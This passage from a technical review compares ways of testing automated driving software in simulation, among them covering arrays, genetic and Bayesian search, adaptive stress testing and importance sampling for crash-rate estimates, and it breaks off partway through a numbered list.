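For three-way coverage, the method starts from the 1,000 combinations of the first three parameters. The resulting test set is often somewhat larger than the minimum, but Lei, Kacker and colleagues (2007) note in *IPOG/IPOG-D* that the method is deterministic, so the same list of parameters always gives the same tests.

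The reduction in tests grows with the number of parameters. Ten yes-or-no parameters have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three of them, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. For 20 parameters with ten values each, a full grid would need 10²⁰ tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, report that one tool covers all pairs of values in 180 tests and estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover all combinations of four values. At ten seconds each, 20,000 tests would take one simulator about 56 hours.

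### Input models and impossible combinations

Before generating tests, the tester needs an input model, which lists the parameters, their values and the combinations that cannot occur. One source is an ontology, a formal list of road users, road types and other elements, with their properties and relations. Each property becomes a parameter with the same permitted values. If the ontology lists cars, trucks and motorcycles as kinds of vehicle, vehicle type becomes a parameter with three values. A rule that pedestrians cannot be on a motorway becomes a constraint. *Autonomous Systems*, a collection of projects compiled by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a 2018 method that converts ontologies into input models automatically and turns the resulting combinations into simulator runs.

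Birkemeyer and colleagues use a feature model instead, a tree that marks each element of a scenario as mandatory, optional or one of several alternatives. Theirs has 193 entries for testing adaptive cruise control, the function that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that driving random routes is unlikely to cover roundabouts adequately, whereas a tester using either kind of model can include them in the test set by listing them as a type of road.

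*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates constraints with three categories: weather (sunny, rainy or cloudy), road (straight or T-junction) and manoeuvre (drive straight on, turn left or make a U-turn). There are 18 combinations, but a car cannot turn left on a straight road, which rules out three of them. It also rules out one of the 21 pairs of values from different categories, leaving 20 to cover. Nine tests can cover them all, and fewer cannot, because each test contains only one of the nine pairs of weather and manoeuvre.

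The generator has to apply the constraints while it builds the set. In the braking example, a tester might exclude starting positions with a time-to-collision below one second, since even good braking may not prevent those crashes. This removes 160 of the 10,000 combinations but leaves every pair of values possible, because a high closing speed is acceptable at a longer gap. If the tester instead built the 100-test pairwise set first and then deleted an excluded test, the set would lose six pairs, because each pair appears in only one test.

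### ComOpT on the Apollo driving software

Li and colleagues applied this method to Apollo 6, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulated part of San Francisco. Their tool, ComOpT, builds the list by repeatedly using an optimisation program, rather than IPOG, to find the feasible combination that would cover the most new pairs. They stopped after 15 combinations and ran each with three different choices of location and detailed settings, for 45 runs in total. In 39 of them something undesirable happened, mostly failures of ordinary driving such as hard braking or leaving the planned route. Five were safety-critical, meaning that Apollo collided with something or came very close.

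ComOpT then varied runs that had gone well. It picked a point on Apollo's path, added a vehicle timed to reach that point just before Apollo did, and adjusted the starting distance after each simulation. Of the 273 runs produced this way, 130 (48%) were safety-critical, compared with 11% before. The team identified faults including failures to make simple right turns, keep a safe distance, and stop at red lights when there was room. ComOpT won a 2021 testing competition with more than 110 entrants.

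The second stage, an adaptive search, produced most of the dangerous runs. The pairwise stage gave it varied starting points, but Li and colleagues included no random baseline, so their results do not show whether 15 randomly chosen combinations would have worked as well. They also do not separate the collisions that a good driver could have avoided from the rest. Their coverage is relative to the map, which had no roundabouts and no roads where the rules allowed Apollo to overtake in the oncoming lane.

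### How many conditions a failure needs

The argument for covering arrays depends on how many parameters have to interact to cause a failure. If no failure needs more than four, a four-way array will trigger them all, provided the array includes the values that cause them.

Failures in ordinary software usually involve only a few interacting conditions. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Kacker and Kuhn later stated in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody had reported a failure involving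 more than six interacting variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering all combinations of four to six parameters, but warns that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. In one of the studies, researchers had planted the faults themselves. The medical study could use only 109 of 342 recalls because the others lacked the detail needed to count conditions. Failures that require many conditions are probably the hardest to reproduce and explain, so such records may undercount them.

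Driving differs from most of this software in two ways that Kuhn and colleagues name as limits of the method. Its inputs are mostly continuous, so the tester has to divide them into classes and assume that the system behaves the same way for every value in a class. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for tests that depend on the order of events. A driving system runs in real time, and its braking can depend on what it detected a second earlier.

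The little direct evidence about driving suggests that covering pairs of parameters is not enough. *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing to Verify Automated Driving Functions* (Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues, 2021) examined crashes found in two emergency-braking systems and concluded that at least four parameters had to interact for a high probability of critical scenarios. NIST cites a fatal crash of a Tesla running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, as a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in simulators that learn to generate traffic, counts pairs because driving failures often come from context and behaviour together, but this reasoning does not show that pairs are enough.

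In the four-parameter braking example, four-way coverage requires the full grid of 10,000 tests. With 20 parameters, it requires 20,000 tests, a tiny fraction of the full grid. For autonomous systems, NIST recommends covering combinations of five to seven parameters. Six-way coverage of ten-valued parameters needs at least a million tests, which would take at least 116 days on one simulator. A thousand simulators could run a million tests in under three hours.

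### What the tester leaves out

These guarantees cover only the parameters and values in the input model. Zhang and colleagues know of no method to define an operational design domain completely. An investigator could name the truck's colour as a factor after the Tesla crash, but a tester would have had to think of it beforehand. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, accept that systematic methods can narrow the gap between the conditions experts list and those that matter, but say that completeness cannot be guaranteed.

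Even the parameters of a familiar scenario can mislead. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) examined the scenarios in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. They simulated 482 cases from the highD motorway recordings in which the car ahead braked harder than 2 m/s², running each at ten following distances with four models of a skilled driver. They then repeated the simulations with the recorded braking replaced by a constant deceleration, which both the regulation and the braking example here assume.

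The simplified version generally agreed poorly with the original, mainly because it missed failures that the recorded braking had caused. It agreed perfectly for one driver model on two measures of danger, but that model failed nearly every run by both measures. Describing the lead car's speed over time with five numbers, derived statistically from the recordings, gave the best agreement throughout.

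This is a serious problem for designed sets, but also for distributions fitted to recorded data and for searches, which usually work on a logical scenario too. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the parameters chosen. Publishing the input model at least makes the choice visible, but it does not show how much coverage is enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that combinatorial methods have no systematic way to decide what coverage would be meaningful.

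The choice of values is easier to improve. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that a speed that is representative on a straight road may not be in a sharp bend. They planted faults in 50 copies of an adaptive cruise control and compared ways of choosing values. They started from a combinatorial design because Klück and others had found it better at detecting faults than search. The standard pairwise set had 80 tests and used a fixed value, chosen by experts, for each part of a parameter's range. When they drew a random value from each part instead, the 80 tests detected significantly more of the faulty copies. When they covered only pairs of the discrete parameters and drew the continuous ones from their whole ranges, 30 tests did about as well as the 80 with fixed values. The experiment used a single driver-assistance function with artificial faults, so the gain may not be as large for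 other systems or real faults. Changing the values also makes it harder for developers to tune a system to a known list, but the tester has to record each value drawn so that the tests can be repeated.

### Neural networks and rare cells

Testers who use a grid usually assume that a system that passes at 20 m and 30 m will also pass at 25 m. Neurohr and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe for systems that use machine learning to interpret sensor data, because a minor change in the input can make a neural network misclassify it. A finer grid narrows the gaps but doesn't close them, and adds many redundant tests elsewhere.

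Drawing random values within each cell, as Birkemeyer and colleagues do, helps if the tester repeats the set with new draws, which test different points. The tests are still unlikely to find a very small failure region. For example, 100 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding one that fills a ten-thousandth of the parameter space. An adaptive search that looks for worse scenarios near bad ones depends just as much on smoothness, so erratic networks aren't a clear reason to prefer search. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only Apollo's planning and control, with the simulator supplying other road users' positions.

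Designed sets can expose larger weaknesses in a network. *Paracosm* reports a test, with three discrete parameters, of a network that marks the road in camera images. The network correctly identified 89% of the road when all the parameter values matched those in the training data, and 9% when all of them differed.

Giving every cell equal weight is harder to defend when the tester wants a crash rate. A pairwise set includes both a car at 35 m/s closing on one at 12.5 m/s and two cars at similar speeds, regardless of how often each occurs in traffic, so the share of failed tests does not indicate how often the system would crash. Equal weight is meant for finding faults. NIST argues that other tests would very probably omit rare combinations, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that choosing values by their frequency in traffic can discard rare but critical cases.

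Zhou and colleagues describe a compromise in which the tester uses a combinatorial set to choose intervals for each parameter, then draws exact values inside each interval according to their real-world probabilities. The tests still cover every combination of intervals that the design requires, but with more realistic values. To turn the results into a crash rate, the tester would also have to weight each combination by how often it occurs in real traffic, which would require recorded traffic data that the combinatorial set alone does not need.

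## The case for adaptive search

A tester who replays recorded traffic or works through a covering array runs the same tests whatever the early results are. Researchers who favour adaptive search think this wastes information. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that mature systems rarely fail, so a tester who samples scenarios without searching for failures may need a very large number of simulations to find one. Even a run that passes shows how close the system came to failing. If a car stops 3 m short of the vehicle ahead in one test and 30 m short in another, the next test should resemble the 3 m case.

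*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares random sampling with a search algorithm on a mathematical function that stands in for a driving system. The function has four parameters, and about one part in 24,000 of its range is hazardous. Each method had 30,000 tests. In that many tests, random sampling would hit a hazardous point only once or twice on average, with a 29% chance of hitting none. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each method's results separated hazardous points from safe ones, random sampling scored 0.029 and the search scored 0.962.

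The function has four smooth peaks, which suit an algorithm that looks for higher values. In a simulated cut-in with three parameters, random sampling did much better than it had on this function, with 0.855 against 0.947 for the search.

Another argument for adaptive search is that it is harder to game. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles*, note that a carmaker can tune its software to do well on a fixed, published set of tests while the software still fails elsewhere. An adaptive search produces different tests for each system, so the carmaker has no list to tune to.

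### The search loop

Most searches repeatedly propose scenarios, simulate them, score the runs, and update the estimate of where failures lie. The first batch is usually a random or Latin hypercube sample.

The fitness function has to measure degrees of danger. A test oracle returns only pass or fail, so it gives the algorithm no direction while every run passes. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple fitness function. If the vehicles miss each other, the score is minus the smallest distance between them, and if they collide, it is half the speed at which they meet. The score therefore rises as a miss gets closer or a crash gets faster.

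A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps the highest-scoring scenarios as parents, combines their values to make new scenarios (crossover), and changes some values at random (mutation). In the braking example, if the car under test starts braking one second after the lead car and decelerates at 8 m/s², the search might go as follows.

| Round | Own speed (m/s) | Lead speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Lead deceleration (m/s²) | Closest distance |
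|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 22.9 m |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16.0 m |
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 70 | 2.4 | 58.9 m |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 3.2 | 50.0 m |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 2.9 m |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 36.0 m |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 4.8 | crash |
| 3 | 25 | 22.5 | 20 | 4 | 10.2 m |

The four scenarios in round 1 are random. The two with the smallest distances, 22.9 m and 16.0 m, become parents and swap values in round 2. One child combines the speeds of the first parent with the gap and deceleration of the second, and comes within 2.9 m of a crash. In round 3 the algorithm makes two copies of that child and changes one value in each. In one copy, the lead car brakes harder, which causes a crash at a closing speed of about 4 m/s. This scores 2, compared with −2.9 for the original. Crashes are common in these parameter ranges, so random tests would soon find one too. The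 search would save many more tests if only one scenario in 24,000 led to a crash.

### Genetic algorithms with many objectives

Testers often want to score a run on more than one measure, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian and how fast it was going at the time. Many genetic algorithms use Pareto ranking, in which one run beats another if it is at least as dangerous on every score and more dangerous on at least one. A run that passes 2 m from a pedestrian at 10 m/s beats one that passes 5 m away at 8 m/s, but neither beats nor loses to one that passes 4 m away at 15 m/s. The algorithm keeps the unbeaten runs and breeds new ones from them. There is a proof that Pareto search covers failure regions poorly, so the unbeaten runs are not a reliable picture of all the failures.

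When there are dozens of safety rules to test, breaking each rule at least once matters more than exploring trade-offs between scores. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) present FITEST, a genetic algorithm designed to find these violations. They used it to test two versions of an industrial system with four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. When the functions issue conflicting commands, an integration component decides which ones reach the brakes and the accelerator. If it lets cruise control speed up while pedestrian protection is commanding the car to brake, the car may hit someone even though each function works properly alone.

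FITEST has a separate objective for every pairing of a safety requirement with a branch of the integration component's program. Each objective has a score from 0 to 3, which the search tries to lower:

- Above 2, the run has not reached the branch.
- Between 1 and 2, it has reached the branch, but the component has not replaced a function's command with a less safe one.
- Between 0 and 1, the component has done so, but the car has not broken the requirement.
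- At 0, the car has broken it.

FITEST's first population has as many tests as there are objectives, spread widely over the parameter ranges. After each round, FITEST stores any test that reached 0 on an objective and drops that objective. It keeps only the closest test for each remaining objective and breeds new tests from those. The population shrinks as objectives drop out, which saves time because one simulation takes up to a few minutes. An earlier algorithm with a constant population of 50 needed more than 24 hours for ten rounds.

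Over 20 searches of 12 hours each, FITEST found an average of 5.9 interaction failures in one version of the system and 7.2 in the other. The researchers showed four of these, chosen at random, to the company's engineers, who had not known about any of them. The engineers confirmed that all four were real and identified ways to fix them.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is meant for simulations too slow for the thousands of runs that genetic algorithms can need. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) describe the usual version in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*. A few initial runs, typically two to five per parameter, train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the score of any untested scenario and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition rule uses both to pick the next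 scenario. The simulator runs it, and the result updates the surrogate.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. The correlation between the scores of two scenarios that differ by a distance d in one parameter is

ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the length-scale, sets how quickly the similarity fades. Awasthi and colleagues estimate a separate length-scale for each parameter from the data. Suppose the length-scale for the gap is 20 m and the tester has run one scenario. For a scenario with a gap 10 m longer, ρ is 0.88. The uncertainty of its predicted score, as a standard deviation, is √(1 − ρ²) times what it was before any test, or about 47%. At 40 m, ρ is only 0.14 and the uncertainty is still 99% of its original value. With more runs, the prediction is a weighted combination of all their scores.

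One acquisition rule, the probability of improvement, picks the scenario most likely to beat the best score so far:

probability of improvement = Φ((μ − best − ξ) / σ).

μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation, and ξ is a margin that the tester can raise to encourage exploration. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Suppose the best run so far came within 2.9 m, a score of −2.9, and ξ is zero. A scenario close to earlier tests has a predicted score of −4 with a standard deviation of 1, which gives it a 14% chance of doing better. An unexplored scenario has a predicted score of −12 with a standard deviation of 10, which gives it an 18% chance. The rule therefore picks the unexplored scenario, although its predicted score is worse.

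Awasthi and colleagues mainly use Thompson sampling instead. It draws a random function that fits the surrogate's predictions and uncertainties, then tests the scenario where that function is highest. The draws vary most where the surrogate is uncertain, so the search keeps exploring there.

One study tested adaptive search on a motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path, on a simulated straight, two-lane highway with a slower vehicle ahead. The search found the groups of failures, such as leaving the road, with roughly 10 to 100 times fewer runs than a full grid. That comparison overstates the search's advantage. A full grid takes more runs than any other designed set, and the search could stop once it had found one case in every group that the grid had revealed. A tester who had not already run the grid would not know when to stop.

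### Reinforcement learning and the likeliest failure

Genetic algorithms and Bayesian optimisation usually choose a scenario's parameters before the run starts, but reinforcement learning can choose events during the run. In this form of machine learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. For example, it might control the lead car and decide at every time step whether to brake, earning a reward if the car behind crashes.

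Adaptive stress testing uses this approach to look for the most likely failure instead of the most severe. Lee and colleagues argue that a tester can almost always force a failure somehow, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. Such a crash is unavoidable and tells the engineers little. The method therefore needs a model of how probable each disturbance is, such as a movement by another driver or an error in a sensor. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so an algorithm can add their logarithms instead and look for the run with the highest sum that still ends in a failure:

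maximise ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_T).

Here p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given the situation at that moment. Suppose the car under test crashes if the lead driver brakes very hard for three seconds or moderately for five. If each second of very hard braking has a probability of 1 in 100 and each second of moderate braking 1 in 10, the two sequences have probabilities of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000. The sums of ln p(xₜ) are −13.8 and −11.5, so the search reports the moderate braking, the more likely of the two.

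Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and tries the promising branches more often, with a bonus for rarely visited ones. Their version needs no access to the simulator's internal state. It controls only the random number generator, and the same choices always replay the same run. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, to find the most likely near mid-air collisions. They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, using a variant that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. This variant partly counters the argument that only a fixed list of tests can compare two versions of a system, though it doesn't measure how common the differences are.

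*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to cars. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, and found them more efficiently. That solver had to start from scratch for each set of initial conditions. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removes this limit with a new solver, demonstrated on a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

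Awasthi and colleagues object that reinforcement learning has to start over whenever the system under test changes, which makes it inefficient during development, when software changes constantly. Koren and Kochenderfer's solver spreads training over many starting conditions but still has to be retrained for new software.

### Worst case, boundary or whole failure region

"Finding critical scenarios" can mean three different things, and papers often mix them.

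A worst-case search tries to find the highest score. In the braking example, one scenario with that score has the car under test at 35 m/s, 30 m behind a car that is doing 12.5 m/s and starts braking at 8 m/s². The cars would collide at a closing speed of 30.5 m/s. Even immediate braking could not prevent that crash, so a worst-case search is useful only if the tester first excludes starting conditions that no driver could handle.

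A boundary search looks for the point where the system starts to fail. In the genetic example, the car avoided a crash when the lead car braked at 4 m/s² and crashed when it braked at 4.8. A run at 4.4 would end with half a metre to spare and a run at 4.6 would end in a crash, so two more tests would place the boundary between those values. Engineers learn how much margin the system has, and can check whether the boundary has moved after a software update.

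The hardest aim is to map the whole failure region, including any disconnected parts. If the same car also failed to recognise slow lorries at long range, refining the boundary at a gap of 20 m would not reveal that failure.

Wu and colleagues search for the boundary between safe and hazardous runs to map the hazardous region. Their algorithm divides the parameter space into smaller and smaller boxes and gives a bonus to boxes that contain both kinds of run. The bonus is largest where the runs closest to the danger threshold are still far from it, because the boundary there is poorly known. After the search, the algorithm draws a box around the hazardous runs in each part of the space and merges boxes that adjoin or overlap.

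In the cut-in experiment, the researchers established the true hazardous region with a grid of 27,000 runs, while the search used 2,750. The boundary bonus raised the score for the boxes' overlap with the true region from 0.876 to 0.911, and the score for how well their centres matched from 0.778 to 0.911. The score for telling hazardous scenarios from safe ones hardly changed (0.947 with the bonus and 0.953 without). But the true region was roughly rectangular, which suits a method that draws boxes, and in the four-parameter function the overlap fell to 0.845.

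### Mixing cheap and accurate simulation

A detailed simulator that generates lidar or camera data may take minutes per scenario. A simpler one that gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users is faster but misses many failures. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, combine the two. They ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During the search, a genetic algorithm with Pareto ranking proposes scenarios. If the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, the simpler simulator runs the scenario. Otherwise, the detailed one does.

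The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When the results differed, the simulator that needs less compute had usually missed a failure.

The researchers compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a surrogate-assisted search, which skips the simulation when a model trained on accurate runs can predict the result confidently. The table gives the number of failures per search that the accurate simulator confirmed, averaged over six searches.

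| Test | Time per search | Cheap only | Accurate only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian (Autoware Mini) | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change in traffic (FrenetiX) | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

In the pedestrian test, SimFusion needed 44 seconds per confirmed failure. Including the 7.4 hours of collecting training runs raises this to 62 seconds, compared with 99 for the surrogate-assisted search with its own training included. But Sorokin and colleagues spread the set-up time over six searches. With a single three-hour search, SimFusion would need about 150 seconds per failure, slightly more than the roughly 142 that the accurate simulator needed alone. SimFusion saves time when a team tests the same system repeatedly, provided that software updates don't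 make the classifier out of date.

Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier for the gains. SimFusion found 17% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random when testing Autoware Mini, and 22% more when testing FrenetiX. The FrenetiX result implies that random choice found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the accurate simulator alone. Most of the improvement there seems to come from mixing in a simulator that takes less compute, and the classifier adds a smaller amount.

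The low-fidelity simulator also misses some failures. When a sample of scenarios that had passed in it was rerun in the high-fidelity simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% in the lane-change test. The comparison included only search methods, so it doesn't show how SimFusion would perform against random or combinatorial tests.

### Local optima and repeated failures

A search that always moves towards higher scores can get stuck at a local optimum, a scenario that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Huang and colleagues, who choose each track test with a Gaussian process, can guarantee only that their method for picking the next test reaches a local optimum, and they suggest starting it from several points. If a tenth of random starting points lead to a particular failure, 22 independent starts have a 90% chance of finding it. But each start uses part of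 the test budget, and if only one starting point in a thousand leads to the failure, the same chance requires about 2,300 starts. Mutation, Thompson sampling and bonuses for unexplored areas can also help a single search avoid getting stuck. Wu and colleagues also switch off their boundary bonus at random early on, to keep the search from converging too soon.

A search that finds many failures may be finding the same one repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable crashes and to rediscover the same types of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures. *SimFusion* shows that a count of failures can mislead. In its pedestrian test, the surrogate-assisted search found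 more than twice as many failures as the search that used only the accurate simulator. But when the researchers grouped all the failures by similarity, the surrogate-assisted search had found 11% of the groups, the accurate-only search 60%, and the SimFusion method 94%.

Javanmardi and colleagues build variety into a genetic algorithm by dividing the population into species:

1. The algorithm ranks all scenarios by fitness and makes the highest-scoring one the seed of a species.
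2. It goes down the ranking. A scenario similar to an existing seed joins that species, and one unlike all the seeds becomes a new seed.
3. It breeds within each species and copies the seeds into the next generation, so that no species dies out.

Similarity depends on the angle between the two vehicles' headings and the other vehicle's position relative to the car under test, both measured when the vehicles are closest. This separates a rear-end collision from a side impact. The researchers also ran a version that judged similarity by the scenario's parameters, which were each vehicle's arrival time and the other vehicle's speed. At an intersection, the parameter version returned six scenarios of only two collision types, while the collision-angle version returned four scenarios that were all different. At a roundabout, the parameter version returned nine scenarios, eight of them alike, while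 the collision-angle version returned three different ones. These counts come from one search out of ten, but average diversity over all ten was also higher with collision angles.

The experiment demonstrates little beyond the search itself. The car under test follows a fixed path at 5 m/s and never reacts, so no driving system is involved. Each search ran 500 scenarios in each of 60 generations, or about 30,000 simulations. A plain grid with 30 values for each of the three parameters would have taken 27,000, but the researchers did not compare the search with a grid.

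*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) presents a two-stage search that uses conflicts to find a broader range of collision scenarios.

### Fitness functions, tuning and empty results

The choice of fitness function can matter more than the algorithm. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran FITEST with three fitness functions. When the function rewarded only branch coverage of the integration component, the search found an average of 0.4 interaction failures in the first version of the system. Adding the distance to breaking a safety requirement raised the average to 2.1, and also adding whether the component had overridden a safer command raised it to 5.9. The search reached every branch with all three functions, so a tester could not have told them apart by branch coverage alone. The full function was designed to find interaction failures, the only kind counted, so it would not necessarily do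 better on other faults. Designing a good function requires some idea of what might go wrong, a limitation similar to the main weakness of designed test sets, which cover only the conditions the tester thought to list.

Searches also have their own settings, such as population size, mutation rate and length-scales. Javanmardi and colleagues found their similarity thresholds by repeated trial, and Sorokin and colleagues based their settings partly on preliminary runs. These trials also use simulations, which reported budgets may leave out. Settings can also be hard to reproduce. The *SimFusion* paper gives the crossover rate as 0.6 in a table and 0.8 in the text. Some methods reduce the need for tuning by setting values automatically, as FITEST does for its population size and Bayesian optimisation does for its length-scales.

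The hardest objection to answer is that an adaptive search that finds no failures is difficult to interpret. Lee and colleagues accept that such methods generally cannot prove the absence of failures. When random tests all pass, they put a statistical limit on the share of the parameter space where the system fails. Passes in an adaptive search give no such limit, because each test depended on earlier results. The search may have spent most of its runs around one harmless near miss instead of covering the space well.

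Wu and colleagues offer a partial answer with their stopping rule. They divide the parameter space into equal cells, set aside one run from each cell that has any, and train a model on the remaining runs. The search stops only when the runs set aside cover at least 80% of the cells and the model predicts their results well. This guards against stopping while large areas are unexplored, but the search can still miss a failure region smaller than a cell. Testers could also measure how often a search finds faults planted on purpose, as Birkemeyer and colleagues did for combinatorial sets. An empty result would be more reassuring from a search that usually finds planted faults, at least for faults of that kind.

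## Combining search with real-world probabilities

An adaptive search can find crashes quickly but doesn't show how often they would happen on the road. Testing on random samples of recorded traffic gives a crash rate, but by the Monte Carlo formula, estimating that rate with a 30% error takes about 43 crashes, and a competent car may need millions of tests to crash that often. Researchers who want to combine the two methods, many of them at the University of Michigan, argue that a test can stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real traffic, as long as the tester knows how much more often and corrects the estimated crash rate accordingly.

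### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and c(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The crash rate is the sum over all situations:

crash rate = Σ p(x) × c(x).

The tester now draws situations from another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous ones are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

crash rate = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x).

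This estimate averages over situations drawn from q, counting each crash as its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of as 1. If a situation is 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash in it counts as 1/5,000.

Suppose each test is a short stretch of driving. One stretch in 10,000 contains a dangerous cut-in, and the car crashes in 10% of those and never otherwise, so its crash rate is 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling needs about 4.3 million tests for a 30% error. If the tester stages a dangerous cut-in in half the tests, its probability rises from 1/10,000 to 1/2 and its weight is 1/5,000. Each test then contributes 1/5,000 with a probability of 5%, and zero otherwise. The variance of that contribution is

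0.05 × (1/5,000)² − (1/100,000)²,

which is 19 times the square of the crash rate. Under plain sampling it is about 100,000 times the square. The number of tests is therefore

N = 42.7 × 19 ≈ 810.

The tester should see about 40 crashes. Weighting each one by 1/5,000 and dividing by the 810 tests gives a crash rate of about 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would also need about 40 crashes, but it would take 5,300 times as many tests to produce them.

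### The crash type that the sampling misses

Staging a dangerous cut-in in every test would reduce the number of tests to about 380, but the tester would learn nothing about ordinary driving. Even if half the tests use ordinary driving, the method can give badly wrong results.

Suppose the same car has a fault that makes it brake for no reason in one ordinary stretch in 100,000, and the car behind always hits it. The true crash rate is now 2 in 100,000. About 405 of the 810 tests are ordinary, so the chance that any of them includes the phantom braking is about 0.4%. Out of 1,000 teams that ran this test, about 996 would see only cut-in crashes and report a rate near 1 in 100,000, give or take 30%. Their estimate would be half the true rate, and their error range would exclude the true rate.

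The other four teams would see a phantom-braking crash. Ordinary stretches are half as common in the test as on the road, so that crash has a weight of about 2. Their estimates would jump to about 1 in 400, more than 120 times the true rate. The average over all 1,000 teams is correct, but no single team's estimate is. Measuring the combined rate to within 30% would take about 2.1 million tests, the same as plain sampling.

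*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) contains a theorem on the "perils of under-estimation". If the sampling distribution neglects the most likely failure in some part of the failure region, the estimate is systematically too low, yet the error calculated from the test results will probably look small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that two standard techniques can have the same problem: the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the worst cases found so far, and splitting, which restarts runs that have come close to failure.

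The remedy in the 2021 paper guarantees that underestimates don't go undetected, but only under an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Roughly, if one case ends in a crash, so must any case that is worse on every parameter. This is plausible for a car that brakes too late, since a shorter gap and a higher closing speed both make a crash more likely. A car that overlooks slow lorries only at long range would violate it.

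### Altering a few vehicles in simulated traffic

A staged cut-in has only a few parameters, but real traffic involves many drivers who make new decisions every second. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the decisions the tester has altered, and it soon becomes useless as the number of altered decisions grows. With eight neighbouring vehicles each making one decision per second, a minute of traffic contains 480 decisions. If altering each one raised the number of tests needed by 5%, altering five would raise it by 28%, and altering all 480 would multiply it by about 15 billion.

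Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, leave most of the traffic unchanged. They point out that about 91.5% of fatal US crash injuries in 2018 occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles, so changing one vehicle at a time should be enough to produce most crashes.

They first built simulated naturalistic traffic from instrumented cars in Michigan, using more than 186 million data points from highway driving in dry, daylight conditions. For each traffic situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. In the simulation, every vehicle draws a manoeuvre from these frequencies once a second. The naturalistic and adversarial environment then adds the following steps each second:

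1. For every manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle, the software multiplies its frequency in real traffic by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality.
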